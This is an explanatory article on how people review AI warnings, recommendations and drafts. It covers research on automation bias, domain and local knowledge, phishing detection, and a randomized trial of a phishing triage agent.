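# Human review of AI outputs: the expertise needed to judge warnings, recommendations and drafts

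## What reviewing AI output involves and how it fails

In human review of AI output, a reviewer checks what an AI system has produced before it takes effect, and must accept, change or reject it. Organisations rely on this review in email security, medicine, law and public administration, usually because the system makes mistakes and somebody has to answer for the result. The output may be a warning, a recommendation or a draft, and the reviewer's decision differs for each.

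A warning is a claim that something is wrong. Suppose an email filter marks a message to an accounts clerk as phishing, a fraudulent attempt to get passwords or money. The message asks the clerk to pay a regular supplier into a new bank account. In a large company, the flag goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors the company's systems and investigates alerts. An analyst there starts with triage, which means sorting alerts that need action from those that do not, and must decide whether the message is fraudulent. The company may lose the payment if the analyst releases a fraudulent request, but blocking a genuine one annoys the supplier.

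A recommendation is a proposed decision. For example, when software analyzes a chest X-ray and suggests pneumonia, the physician has to decide whether pneumonia is the best explanation for this patient, which includes thinking of conditions the software did not list.

A draft is content for somebody to edit. For example, a language model, the kind of AI that writes text, might write a housing office's letter to a tenant about unpaid rent. The housing officer must decide whether the sum and the dates are right, whether the letter omits something the tenant needs to know, and whether the office can stand behind every sentence. Rather than approve or reject the whole letter, the officer may well keep most of the sentences and rewrite one.

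### The steps of a review

In each case the reviewer has to notice that something may be wrong, gather evidence, judge it, and then accept, correct or reject the output. A review can fail at any of these steps, and an early failure makes the later steps irrelevant.

Errors are hardest to notice in drafts, because nothing in the text marks them. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that language models present invented content in the same fluent and often confident language as true content. One of their examples is a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six cases that did not exist. Looking up any of them would have exposed the problem, but readers have no reason to check a citation they don't suspect.

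The evidence that would settle a doubt about an output usually lies outside it, such as the supplier's phone number on file, the patient's earlier X-rays or the rent ledger. Some of it is local knowledge of the particular network, patient, client or organisation that the output concerns. Reviewers often don't check this evidence. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied this kind of checking with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an automated aid displayed a diagnosis. The readings that could confirm or refute the diagnosis stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them. Each click showed a reading for ten seconds, so the researchers could see which readings each participant had checked. Two to four readings were enough to verify most diagnoses.

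In two earlier studies of this kind, 21% and 75% of participants acted on a wrong diagnosis. The 75% figure comes from Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), who tested only 24 people, so neither figure should be treated as a general rate. Participants who acted on the wrong diagnosis had generally not verified it properly, and only a minority of those who had opened all the necessary readings acted on it.

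That minority failed at judgement, which Manzey and colleagues say can happen in two ways. Some people see the contradiction but discount it in favour of the aid. Others open the right reading but pay so little attention that they don't notice the contradiction, which the researchers compare to looking without seeing. A manager who audits reviewers by which files they opened would rate both groups as diligent.

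A reviewer who judges an output correctly must still act on that judgement, and correcting an output is often more work than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research on advanced AI, cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Some may have noticed the error and left it, while others may have checked less carefully because finding an error would have meant more work.

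### The vocabulary of right and wrong reliance

An email filter that checks 1,000 messages, 100 of them phishing, illustrates the basic terms for warnings. The base rate, the share of all cases that are bad, is 10%. The filter flags 90 of the phishing messages and 90 harmless ones. Its sensitivity, or recall, is the share of bad cases it catches, which is 90%. Its precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad, which is 50%. The 90 harmless messages it flags are false positives, and the 10 phishing messages it misses are false negatives.

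An analyst who carefully reviews the 180 flagged messages can clear the 90 false positives. The ten false negatives never enter the queue, so the analyst cannot catch them.

For the reviewer's own performance, the terms follow from two facts: whether the machine was right, and what the reviewer did.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance (a false objection) |
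| **Machine wrong** | Over-reliance (an error of commission or omission) | Correct override (a catch) |

An override is a reviewer's decision to act against the machine's output, whether or not the decision turns out well. Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that over-reliance is a behavior, while trust is a state of mind. A reviewer in a hurry may accept an output without trusting it much. Causes of under-reliance include overconfidence in one's own ability and distrust after earlier machine errors.

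Over-reliance on AI leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output, as when a physician treats a patient for pneumonia that the software wrongly reported. An error of omission is failing to act because the software raised no flag, as when a physician misses a broken rib on an X-ray because the software didn't mark it. Errors of omission take more work to avoid, because the reviewer must search for what the software missed as well as check what it flagged. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it, can lead to both kinds of error.

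### How to measure a reviewer

To measure how well people review AI output, evaluators need cases where they know the correct answer. Some of the outputs must be wrong, because otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly by always agreeing. Evaluators therefore often insert wrong outputs on purpose, called planted errors, and measure whether reviewers catch them. They also need to compare the reviewer's results with those of people doing the same task unaided, to see which mistakes people would have made anyway, and with the AI's score on its own, to see whether the reviewer improved on it.

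*Automation*, Skitka's final report on research for NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty students performed simulated flight tasks. They tracked a target with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had only the instruments, and half also had an automated aid that prompted them when and how to respond. Across 100 events, the aid failed to give a prompt six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The experimenters had told the aided group that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

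Aided participants missed on average 2.44 of the six unprompted events, or 41%. Unaided participants missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Without that second group, nobody could have known whether the aid had dulled attention or the gauges were simply hard to watch. (Skitka's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on these events at 65%, but her own mean implies 59%.)

The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reported this as an error rate of some 65%, which is the share of wrong instructions followed but is easy to misread as the share of people who followed them. All but one of the aided participants followed at least one wrong instruction, and 23.1% followed all six. Excessive faith in the aid is a poor explanation, because participants estimated that its instructions were right about 82% of the time,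 when the true figure was 94%. Errors were more common among those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring.

Overall, though, the aid helped. The aided group responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, and the unaided group to 83.68. The aid was right on 88, so a person who always followed it would have done almost as well as the average aided participant.

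Skitka's averages also show why a catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer rejects, means little by itself. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. What matters as well is the rate of false objections, the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. Let the machine be wrong in a share *e* of cases, and let the reviewer catch a share *c* of the wrong outputs and object to a share *f* of the right ones. If every catch ends in a right result and every false objection in a wrong one, the final error rate is:

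*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review reduces errors only when *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*. Suppose a machine gets 10 outputs in 100 wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of those and objects to 10% of the rest. The reviewer removes eight errors and adds nine. The final count is 11, one more than with no review at all, although a catch rate of 80% sounds respectable. (The sum treats both sorts of error as equally harmful, which in medicine or security they rarely are.)

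Skitka's participants did better than the aid alone would have, but only by two thirds of an event in a hundred. They still did the right thing about 5.6 times on the 12 events where the aid failed, but went wrong about five times on the 88 where it was right, through slips as well as disagreement.

Her set-up made reviewing easier than it is in most workplaces, since participants had instruments that never failed and could check every prompt at a glance. Planting many errors may also make reviewers more suspicious than they are on an ordinary working day, so the evaluation would not measure their usual behaviour. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they will then stop trusting the system.

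Drafts are harder to score than warnings because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. An evaluator can count the planted errors a reviewer removed from a letter, and should also count the correct statements the reviewer spoiled, but has no answer key for tone or emphasis.

### Where the idea of automation bias came from

Bainbridge was writing about process control, the running of industrial plants such as power stations. She pointed out that a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, yet then asks the operator to check that it is working. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. She added that operators stop monitoring effectively once a system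 has run well for a long time. The classic remedy was to make them keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The same problem arises wherever a reviewer cannot redo the machine's work and can only judge whether the answer seems plausible.

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research, and Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka were using it by 1996. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have electronic displays in place of dials, and defined the bias as using an automated cue as a shortcut that replaces an active search for information. In one set of simulated flights that Aviation Today described, the alert system falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators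 of fire were available. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, so ignorance of that rule cannot explain the error.

Studies conflict on whether people defer more to a machine that recommends a response than to one that only describes the problem. Manzey and colleagues recount a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, in which pilots had to deal with ice on the aircraft. One aid identified the type of icing, and another also recommended a response. Both improved decisions when they were right and made them worse than unaided decisions when they were wrong, but the harm was greater with the aid that recommended a response. In their own first experiment, however, Manzey and colleagues found automation bias regardless of how much of the task the aid took over, which suggests that people may defer even to a plain warning.

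By 1993, researchers studying how people supervise automated systems had a separate term, "complacency", for insufficient monitoring of a system that usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, brought together research on complacency and on bias and explained both through attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring for the operator's attention. Alberdi (2009) had objected that the word "over-reliance" suggests a misleading diagnosis. It encourages managers to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every reason why people miss what an alerting system fails to flag. The objection is fair, because "over-reliance" is useful for recording what a reviewer did but does not identify which step of the review failed.

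Bengio and colleagues drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, for their report of February 2026. They conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that evidence of it in work with generative AI, which produces text and images, has accumulated since their previous report of January 2025. In the annotation experiment, people who viewed AI more favourably were also less likely to correct its errors. In another study they cite, when people wrote with a chatbot's help, both the opinions in the text and the writers' own opinions shifted towards those the chatbot suggested. Writers who then review such a draft are judging it by opinions that the chatbot has already influenced.

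The size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions, and Bengio and colleagues give no single rate for it. They list possible remedies, including accurate expectations of what a system can do and "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff depend too heavily on AI. They caution that how well these measures work depends heavily on context. Independent researchers have little access to records of how people use chatbots, so much of what they know about automation bias still comes from experiments.

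## The knowledge a reviewer needs about the field, the setting and the tool

Suppose the housing office's letter about unpaid rent contains three errors. The first is a threat to change the locks on Friday, in a country where eviction requires a court order. The second is a demand for two months' rent from a tenant who agreed a repayment plan with the office by phone last week. The third is a citation of a court ruling that does not exist.

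An officer with general knowledge of housing law will object to the threat about the locks without knowing anything about the tenant. Only local knowledge reveals the mistake about the rent. The demand is lawful and many tenants do fall two months behind, so a housing lawyer from another town would have no reason to question it. The invented ruling could get past both the lawyer and a colleague who knows the tenant well, especially if the point of law it supports is correct. Someone who knows where the tool tends to fail is most likely to look up the ruling.

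An officer who knows that language models invent sources has a reason to check this particular ruling, but has to search for it to find out that it is invented. Someone who knows housing law or the tenant can tell directly that a sentence is wrong, but only if they read it to check whether it is right.

### How far knowledge of the field goes

In *Effects of cyber security knowledge on attack detection*, Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015) tested the value of general expertise. They built a simplified intrusion detection system, which is software that monitors a network for signs of a break-in. Participants with and without knowledge of network operations and information security had to identify malicious events and decide whether a sequence of events amounted to an attack.

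When judging individual events, participants with security knowledge were better at detecting malicious ones and mislabelled fewer harmless ones, so they were not simply more suspicious. They could also distinguish between types of attack, while the novices' answers did not vary with the type. Expertise helped less in judging the whole sequence of events. Ben-Asher and Gonzalez conclude that judging a sequence accurately requires knowledge of the particular network.

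The same activity can be normal on one network and alarming on another. Gonzalez, Ben-Asher and colleagues (2014), in *Cognition and Technology*, describe a spike in traffic on a retailer's network that could be caused by an approaching holiday, a sale or an attack. Any analyst can check the calendar for holidays, but only someone in touch with the retailer's marketing department would know about the sale. Routine maintenance and new equipment can also look like attacks.

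*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) summarises the 2015 result more strongly, as showing that knowledge of the specific network affected accuracy more than general expertise did. But Ben-Asher and Gonzalez compared people with and without security knowledge, and they inferred their conclusion about the network from the point at which that knowledge stopped helping much. A direct test would compare equally skilled analysts, only some of whom knew the network.

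### What people inside the organisation know

Field research supports the inference. Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi (2009), in *Supporting intrusion detection work practice*, interviewed eleven security experts, held two group discussions, followed a mailing list for a year and surveyed 54 analysts. From this they put together a typical day, in which an analyst arrives to find 38 alerts from the night before and discards several within moments. One is for a web server attack on a machine that he knows has no web server, and another is for a Windows attack on a machine running Linux.

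The software may have matched the attack patterns correctly in both cases, but the attacks could not have worked on those machines. To dismiss the Windows alert, the analyst needs both the general knowledge that such an attack does not affect Linux and the local knowledge that this machine runs Linux.

Local knowledge also goes out of date. Later the same morning, the analyst examines an alert about the company's email server, which he helped to set up. He remembers installing a firewall to block certain connections, then realises that the attack used a connection left open for remote staff. He finds that a software fix for this type of attack exists but nobody has applied it. If he had relied on his memory that the server was protected, he might have dismissed a serious alert.

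The person with the local knowledge is often not a security specialist. Wash, Nthala and Rader (2021), in *Knowledge and Capabilities that Non-Expert Users Bring to Phishing Detection*, surveyed 297 people without technical expertise across the United States. Each respondent described one suspicious email by answering questions based on the steps IT experts use to recognise phishing. The researchers found that ordinary users have information that both filters and IT experts lack. Users know whether they were expecting the message, and what messages of that kind usually look like and ask for. They can also ask people around them for advice, or check with the supposed sender.

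The accounts clerk from the earlier example probably knows whether the supplier normally writes on a Monday, whether an invoice is due and who handles the supplier's billing. The analyst in the SOC sees only a message about a bank account, but the clerk may not know how to tell where the message really came from. The two may review it best together, and the analyst's most useful step may be to phone the clerk.

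Everyone in the survey had already become suspicious of at least one email, so it does not show how often ordinary users notice phishing. The researchers turned away 315 otherwise eligible people who could not remember receiving such an email. Even among those who took part, 16% said they had fallen for a scam email at some point.

Familiarity can also reassure people when it shouldn't. Wash and colleagues describe an earlier role-playing study by Downs and colleagues, in which participants reasoned that a message seemed meant for them, or that it was normal to hear from companies they dealt with. Neither reason helped them recognise well-made phishing. Similarly, a fraudster who copies a supplier's usual invoice relies on it looking familiar to the clerk.

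### What knowing about AI does for reliance

Knowing a tool can mean understanding AI in general, knowing how often this particular tool is right, or knowing which cases it tends to get wrong. Most of the experimental evidence concerns the first two kinds of knowledge, but the third is the one that would help the housing officer decide which sentence to check.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied general understanding of AI among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft, with some of its features hidden, belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They scored each participant's background in AI using a short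 quiz and questions about familiarity and experience.

Among people who received AI advice, those with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. These are estimates from a statistical model, but the raw averages showed a similar pattern. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little overestimate both the technology and their grasp of it, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

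The figures only weakly support the last part of that explanation. The 16% combines changes that were mistakes, because the advice was wrong, with changes that were improvements, because it was right. People with the most AI background changed their answers even less often than people with the least, yet under the theory the first group is well calibrated and the second is averse to AI. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so there were few people at the top of the scale. Because the aid's errors were random, it also had no particular weaknesses that participants could have known about.

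A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), did distinguish right advice from wrong. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the public sample followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of rounds and the cadets in 3.9%.

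Those percentages understate over-reliance because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimated over-reliance at 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. The cadets had scored 77% in practice and the public 52%, so the cadets probably had more opportunities to be misled, yet they were misled less often.

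Kahn and colleagues also report that the public and the cadets rejected correct advice at about the same rate (45.1% and 44.4%), but this result is hard to interpret. The cadets completed 2,360 rounds. About 44% of these came with AI advice, and half of those were easier rounds, which makes about 519. The comparison covers 516 rounds, so it seems to include those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, received confirmation from the AI and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

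Knowledge of AI does not appear to explain the cadets' better results. They had a stronger background in it than the public, averaging 0.41 against 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. But in the statistical model that accounted for several factors together, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, and only membership of the West Point group did. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets also answered in 2025 and the public in 2022, and the cadets were volunteers earning a small course credit, so the study cannot isolate what protected them.

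The cadets made more use of information about the aid itself than the public sample did. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the aid as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in training. In the public sample the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Paying attention to a tool's testing is generally sensible, but in this experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right, so it could not help anyone find the wrong answers. Similarly, if a hospital tells its physicians that a system is 94% accurate, they still don't know which six cases in a hundred to question.

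### Whether people learn from a tool's mistakes

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether using a tool is enough for people to learn how reliable it is. They used questions on science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions and then received AI advice on five of them. For the first four, the advice was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. On the fifth, the AI recommended the wrong answer to a question that the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence (95% on average).

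Half of the participants learned the correct answer after each round, and the other half did not. The researchers also varied the form of the advice. Some participants discussed the question with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and others saw a one-line hint. The table shows the share of participants whose final answer to the fifth question was wrong.

| Advice in the first four rounds | Learned the correct answers | Did not learn them |
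|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, always right | 67% | 38% |
| Chatbot, always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| Hint, always right | 25% | 19% |
| Hint, always wrong | 6% | 16% |

Participants who learned the answers relied much less on a chatbot that had been wrong four times. Among participants who didn't learn the answers, a chatbot that had always been wrong was at least as persuasive as one that had always been right (48% versus 38%, a gap that could easily be chance). These participants could compare the advice with their own strong opinions, but they still didn't learn that the chatbot was unreliable.

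In an earlier experiment, also without feedback, participants rated the bad chatbot as wrong more often than the good one, 4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale. The bad chatbot still persuaded 89% of them on the final question, and the good one persuaded 90%. They had little confidence on that question, which made persuasion easier, but their doubts about the chatbot had no visible effect on what they did.

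A reviewer who knows only that a tool is usually right has a reason to check it less. The participants behind the 67% in the table had correctly learned that the chatbot was reliable, and two thirds of them then gave up a right answer they had been almost certain of because of its advice. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

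Most workplaces are closer to the right-hand column. An analyst who releases a fraudulent email may hear about it weeks later, and a housing officer may never discover that a ruling in a letter was invented. Jones and colleagues, however, made resistance unusually hard by barring participants from looking anything up and allowing the chatbot to give false information. A reviewer with access to a rent ledger or a case database can create the missing feedback, but only by checking deliberately. An organisation that wants its reviewers to know a tool's weak spots will probably have to collect the errors and teach them.

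### Whether experts are protected

People who know more are, to some extent, harder to mislead. Jones and colleagues combined their experiments and estimated that, among people who started with the right answer, a chatbot recommending the wrong one would persuade 82% of those who were 50% sure and still persuade 60% of those who were 90% sure. Confidence is also a poor measure of expertise, since students in one of the experiments averaged 64% confidence on questions they answered correctly about half the time.

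Jones and colleagues recruited non-specialists, using students in three of the experiments and adults from an online panel in the fourth. An expert would have had better reasons for the right answer, but expertise helps only if the reviewer applies it to the output. The pilots who shut down an engine over a false fire message already knew that they needed other evidence, and most of the people misled by the life-support aid had not properly checked the readings. More instruction about engines or life support would not have addressed the main failure in either case.

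Jones and colleagues also found that the students who scored highest on "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, were best at resisting the chatbot. This is a correlation, and it concerns a habit of thought that a test of subject knowledge would not measure.

An organisation can find out whether a reviewer is unable to spot an error or isn't looking for it by planting the same kind of error in two letters. The housing officer receives the first letter during ordinary work, with no hint that it contains a wrong sum, and the second in a separate exercise, with an instruction to check the sum. An officer who finds only the second error has the necessary knowledge and access to the ledger, but isn't checking sums in ordinary work. If the officer misses both errors, the office should find out whether the officer understands how to calculate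 the debt and whether the ledger is up to date.

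## Judging a phishing warning

To judge the warning about the supplier's new bank account, the analyst can examine the message itself and how well it fits the business.

| What to inspect | What points to fraud | What settles little |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's address | A domain (the part after the @ sign) one letter different from the supplier's | The right name beside the address, since anyone can type it |
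| Reply address | Replies go somewhere other than the sender's address | Matching addresses, if a criminal has taken over the mailbox |
| Link targets | A link to a site unrelated to the supplier | The mere presence of a link |
| Attachments | A program with a name like a document's, such as "invoice.pdf.exe" | An ordinary-looking invoice |
| The request | Money must go to a new place, or the sender wants information they shouldn't need | A polite or urgent tone |
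| Fit with the business | No invoice is due, or the supplier knows nothing about the change | A real invoice number, which a criminal may have seen |

### What fluent AI writing changes

Spelling mistakes used to be a popular clue to phishing, but they are now a much weaker one. When Wash and colleagues surveyed ordinary email users in February 2020, 41% said that mistakes or poor quality had stood out in the suspicious message they described. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of research on phishing written by language models, these messages contain fewer obvious errors but can keep the small imperfections that make an email look authentic. The review also reports that attackers can produce personalised messages 96% faster with a model than by hand, so a greeting by name is weak evidence that an email is genuine.

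Tone is also an unreliable sign of phishing. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of personalised phishing written by language models, asked readers what made messages credible or suspicious. Of the comments that used urgency to judge a message, 52.4% treated it as a sign that the message was genuine and 47.6% as a warning sign. One reader found a 48-hour deadline realistic, while another wondered why anyone would apply such pressure. Appeals to authority may be more dangerous, since *SoK* cites research in which adding them made people significantly worse at detecting phishing.

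In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can judge fluent messages from the text alone. They used ChatGPT 5.2 to write pairs of emails to staff at an invented energy company. Each pair had one legitimate and one phishing email with a similar subject and tone. Thirty people recruited online took a short lesson on the signs of phishing and then classified the emails. On the 146 emails that the researchers analysed, participants caught 74.7% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the legitimate ones. For emails about finance and supplier billing, the figures were 72.5% and 13.3%.

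The researchers also counted six features in each email: a link, an attachment, a generic greeting, urgent language, an outside sender and a request for personal information. Each additional feature raised the odds that participants would catch a phishing email by about 46% and lowered the odds that they would recognize a legitimate one by about 32%. Participants were therefore relying on features that harmless emails often share, so phishing emails that leave most of them out will be harder to catch. Confidence was only a rough guide to accuracy, averaging 80 out of 100 for correct answers and 70 for wrong ones.

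The experiment included no human-written phishing for comparison, so it can't show how much harder AI has made the task. Participants also lacked their best evidence because the company was imaginary. They couldn't know what was normal there, and they had no supplier to phone.

The sender's address, the link targets and the request are still worth checking when an email is well written, because fluent writing doesn't give a criminal control of the supplier's real email address or remove the need to redirect the money. But a criminal can break into the supplier's mailbox, which *Phishing psychology* (2019), an article by the security software company Kaspersky, mentions as one way past email filters. The sender's address is then genuine, and the message may continue a real conversation about a real invoice.

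Phoning the supplier on a number already on file still works in that case, because the answer doesn't depend on anything in the email. One of Wash and colleagues' respondents received an emailed fraud alert that asked them to call a company. The respondent called the number in the email, became uneasy about the questions and hung up. They then called a number they already knew and learned that the alert was genuine but badly written.

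### How experts become suspicious

For *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, Wash (2020) interviewed 21 IT experts about phishing messages they had recognised in their own inboxes. The experts had first read each message as an ordinary email, rather than checking addresses and links, and had investigated only after becoming suspicious. Wash divides the process into three stages, which the supplier's message can illustrate.

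Suppose no filter has flagged the message. It appears to come from Martin, the supplier's sales manager. In it, he tells the accounts clerk that his firm has changed banks and would like invoice 4471 paid into the new account. In the first stage, the clerk takes this at face value and tries to work out what Martin wants and how it relates to her other work. The invoice exists and is due on Friday. But she notices that Martin usually phones about anything unusual, and that payment requests normally come from his billing office.

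Neither discrepancy means much alone, but together they make the clerk want another explanation. Wash found that some feature of the email, usually a link the sender wants the reader to click, then reminds the expert of phishing. For the clerk, that feature may be the new account number.

She is now in the second stage, suspicion, and looks for details that would help her choose between the two explanations. A sender's domain that differs from the supplier's by one letter is strong evidence of fraud. Even if the domain is correct, a criminal may be using Martin's mailbox, so she phones the billing office on the number in her records. In the third stage, she deals with the message. If the billing office knows nothing about a new account, she holds the payment and reports the email to the SOC.

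Wash's experts were recalling successes, so the stages describe how detection happens when it works and don't show how often it fails. Wash and colleagues later found that people without technical training also notice discrepancies and investigate them, but they couldn't tell from their survey whether the steps come in the same order.

In *You’re just as good as a cybersecurity expert* (The Next Web, 2021), an article for a general audience, Wash argues that most people are good at noticing oddities, and that the hard part is remembering that phishing might explain them. Interviewees who were good at spotting phishing could recount particular incidents. He gives the example of MacEwan University, where in 2017 an employee received a request, apparently from a construction contractor, to change the account for almost $12 million in payments. The university discovered the fraud when the real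 contractor called a week later to ask about the money.

People also don't always act on an oddity they notice. For *How Non-Experts Try to Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, Nthala and Wash sent a fake message from "IT Services" to 31 university employees and interviewed them a few days later. Most had looked only at the sender's name. One woman, who sorted her inbox by sender, saw that the message wasn't grouped with earlier emails from the IT department. She followed the link anyway, partly because she had recently argued with her boss about an email she hadn't acted on. Sixteen participants tried to log in on the fake page, but only six participants remembered the page when interviewed.

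The third stage matters more to an organisation than to the recipient of the email, because a report lets the SOC remove the message from every inbox, while deleting it protects only the recipient. Of Wash and colleagues' respondents, 78% deleted the suspicious message and 32% clicked a button to report it.

A report can also give the SOC local knowledge it lacks. *I didn't click* (Pilavakis, Jenkins and colleagues, 2023) analysed 270 phishing reports to a university help desk and found that 57% contained more than a bare report or a question about whether the email was phishing. Some people explained that the sender's address wasn't what they expected. The staff often had too many reports to read individually, so they sent a standard reply to all reports with similar subject lines at once. An analyst working this way may never see the clerk's comment that Martin always phones first.

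A filter's warning makes the reader think of phishing immediately, so the reader can skip the step that Wash considers hardest. A verdict that the message is harmless may instead give the reader a reason to dismiss whatever seems odd. A trial at Microsoft tested both kinds of verdict on professional analysts.

### Microsoft's trial of a triage agent

Staff at a large company may report hundreds or thousands of suspected phishing emails each week, and most turn out to be harmless. Microsoft has built an AI agent, a program that works through a task by itself, to examine each reported email, judge whether it is malicious, and write a short explanation. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested how the agent's verdicts affect the people who review them.

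Bono took 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts determined that 11 were malicious and 82 harmless. The agent had judged every one correctly, so Bono had to plant errors. He made ten false negatives by relabelling malicious emails as harmless and attaching an explanation taken from a comparable harmless email. He also made five false positives.

The participants were 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft. Each reviewed 25 emails, five of which were real attacks. The agent had judged 23 of the emails correctly, four as malicious and 19 as harmless. The other two were a planted false negative and a planted false positive. For each email, analysts could open a folder with screenshots, the message's code, a list of links, pictures of where they led and safe copies of attachments.

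Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- The 52 unaided analysts received the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
- The 56 "aware" analysts saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the five emails it called malicious at the front of the queue. Bono told them that its malicious verdicts were right about 80% of the time and its harmless verdicts about 95%, which matched the queue.
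- The 59 "blind" analysts received the emails in the same order as the aware group, but without verdicts or any mention of AI.

The table compares the aware group with the unaided baseline.

| Kind of email | What the analyst did | Aware | Unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent right | Called it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, agent right | Called it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Planted false positive | Wrongly called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
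| Planted false negative | Wrongly called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

The last row has the clearest evidence of harm. Each analyst saw one planted false negative, so the percentages mean that about 26 of the 56 aware analysts and nine of the 52 unaided ones missed it. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap (p = 0.001). The aware group did much better than the unaided group on harmless emails that the agent had judged correctly. A "harmless" verdict from the agent made analysts more likely to clear an email, whether or not it was safe.

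Malicious verdicts had no such clear effect. About half of each group confirmed the planted false positives, and the gap of six percentage points could easily be chance. Aware analysts spent 53% more time than unaided ones on malicious emails (Bono's timing table mixes incompatible units, so only its percentages are usable). Bono concludes that they weren't rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts. That is reasonable, but reviewers who confirm half of the false positives aren't much of a check, even if they work hard.

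Analysts with less than a year's experience had recall 8 to 9 percentage points higher than the others, which Bono attributes to junior analysts spending more of their working day on reported phishing. He doesn't give their false alarm rate, so they may simply have flagged more of everything.

The unaided analysts called 35% of the ordinary harmless emails malicious, while Winokur and colleagues' lay participants wrongly flagged 11.2%. The two studies used different emails, and an employee had already found each email in Bono's trial suspicious. The scoring probably also contributed to the analysts' false alarms. Analysts earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one, so flagging a message earned more points on average whenever they thought it had more than a 20% chance of being malicious. Pay also depended on speed, which discouraged long investigations.

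### Whether anyone should read the emails an agent calls harmless

Microsoft's product closes the emails it classifies as harmless, so analysts review only the ones it flags. Bono defends this arrangement by arguing that analysts are likely to agree with that classification anyway, so reading those emails takes time and adds little protection.

His own rates make it possible to calculate the result of each arrangement for a queue with five attacks and 20 harmless emails.

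| Arrangement | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Analyst reads only the five flagged emails | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Analyst reads all 25, with verdicts | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Unaided analyst reads all 25 | 4.1 | 7.1 |

Reading the 20 emails that the agent calls harmless adds about 0.5 caught attacks and 2.7 false alarms per queue. Leaving aside the analyst's time, this is worthwhile if a missed attack does more than about five times the damage of a false alarm. Under Bono's scoring, which weighted an attack four times as heavily as a harmless email, it is not quite worthwhile.

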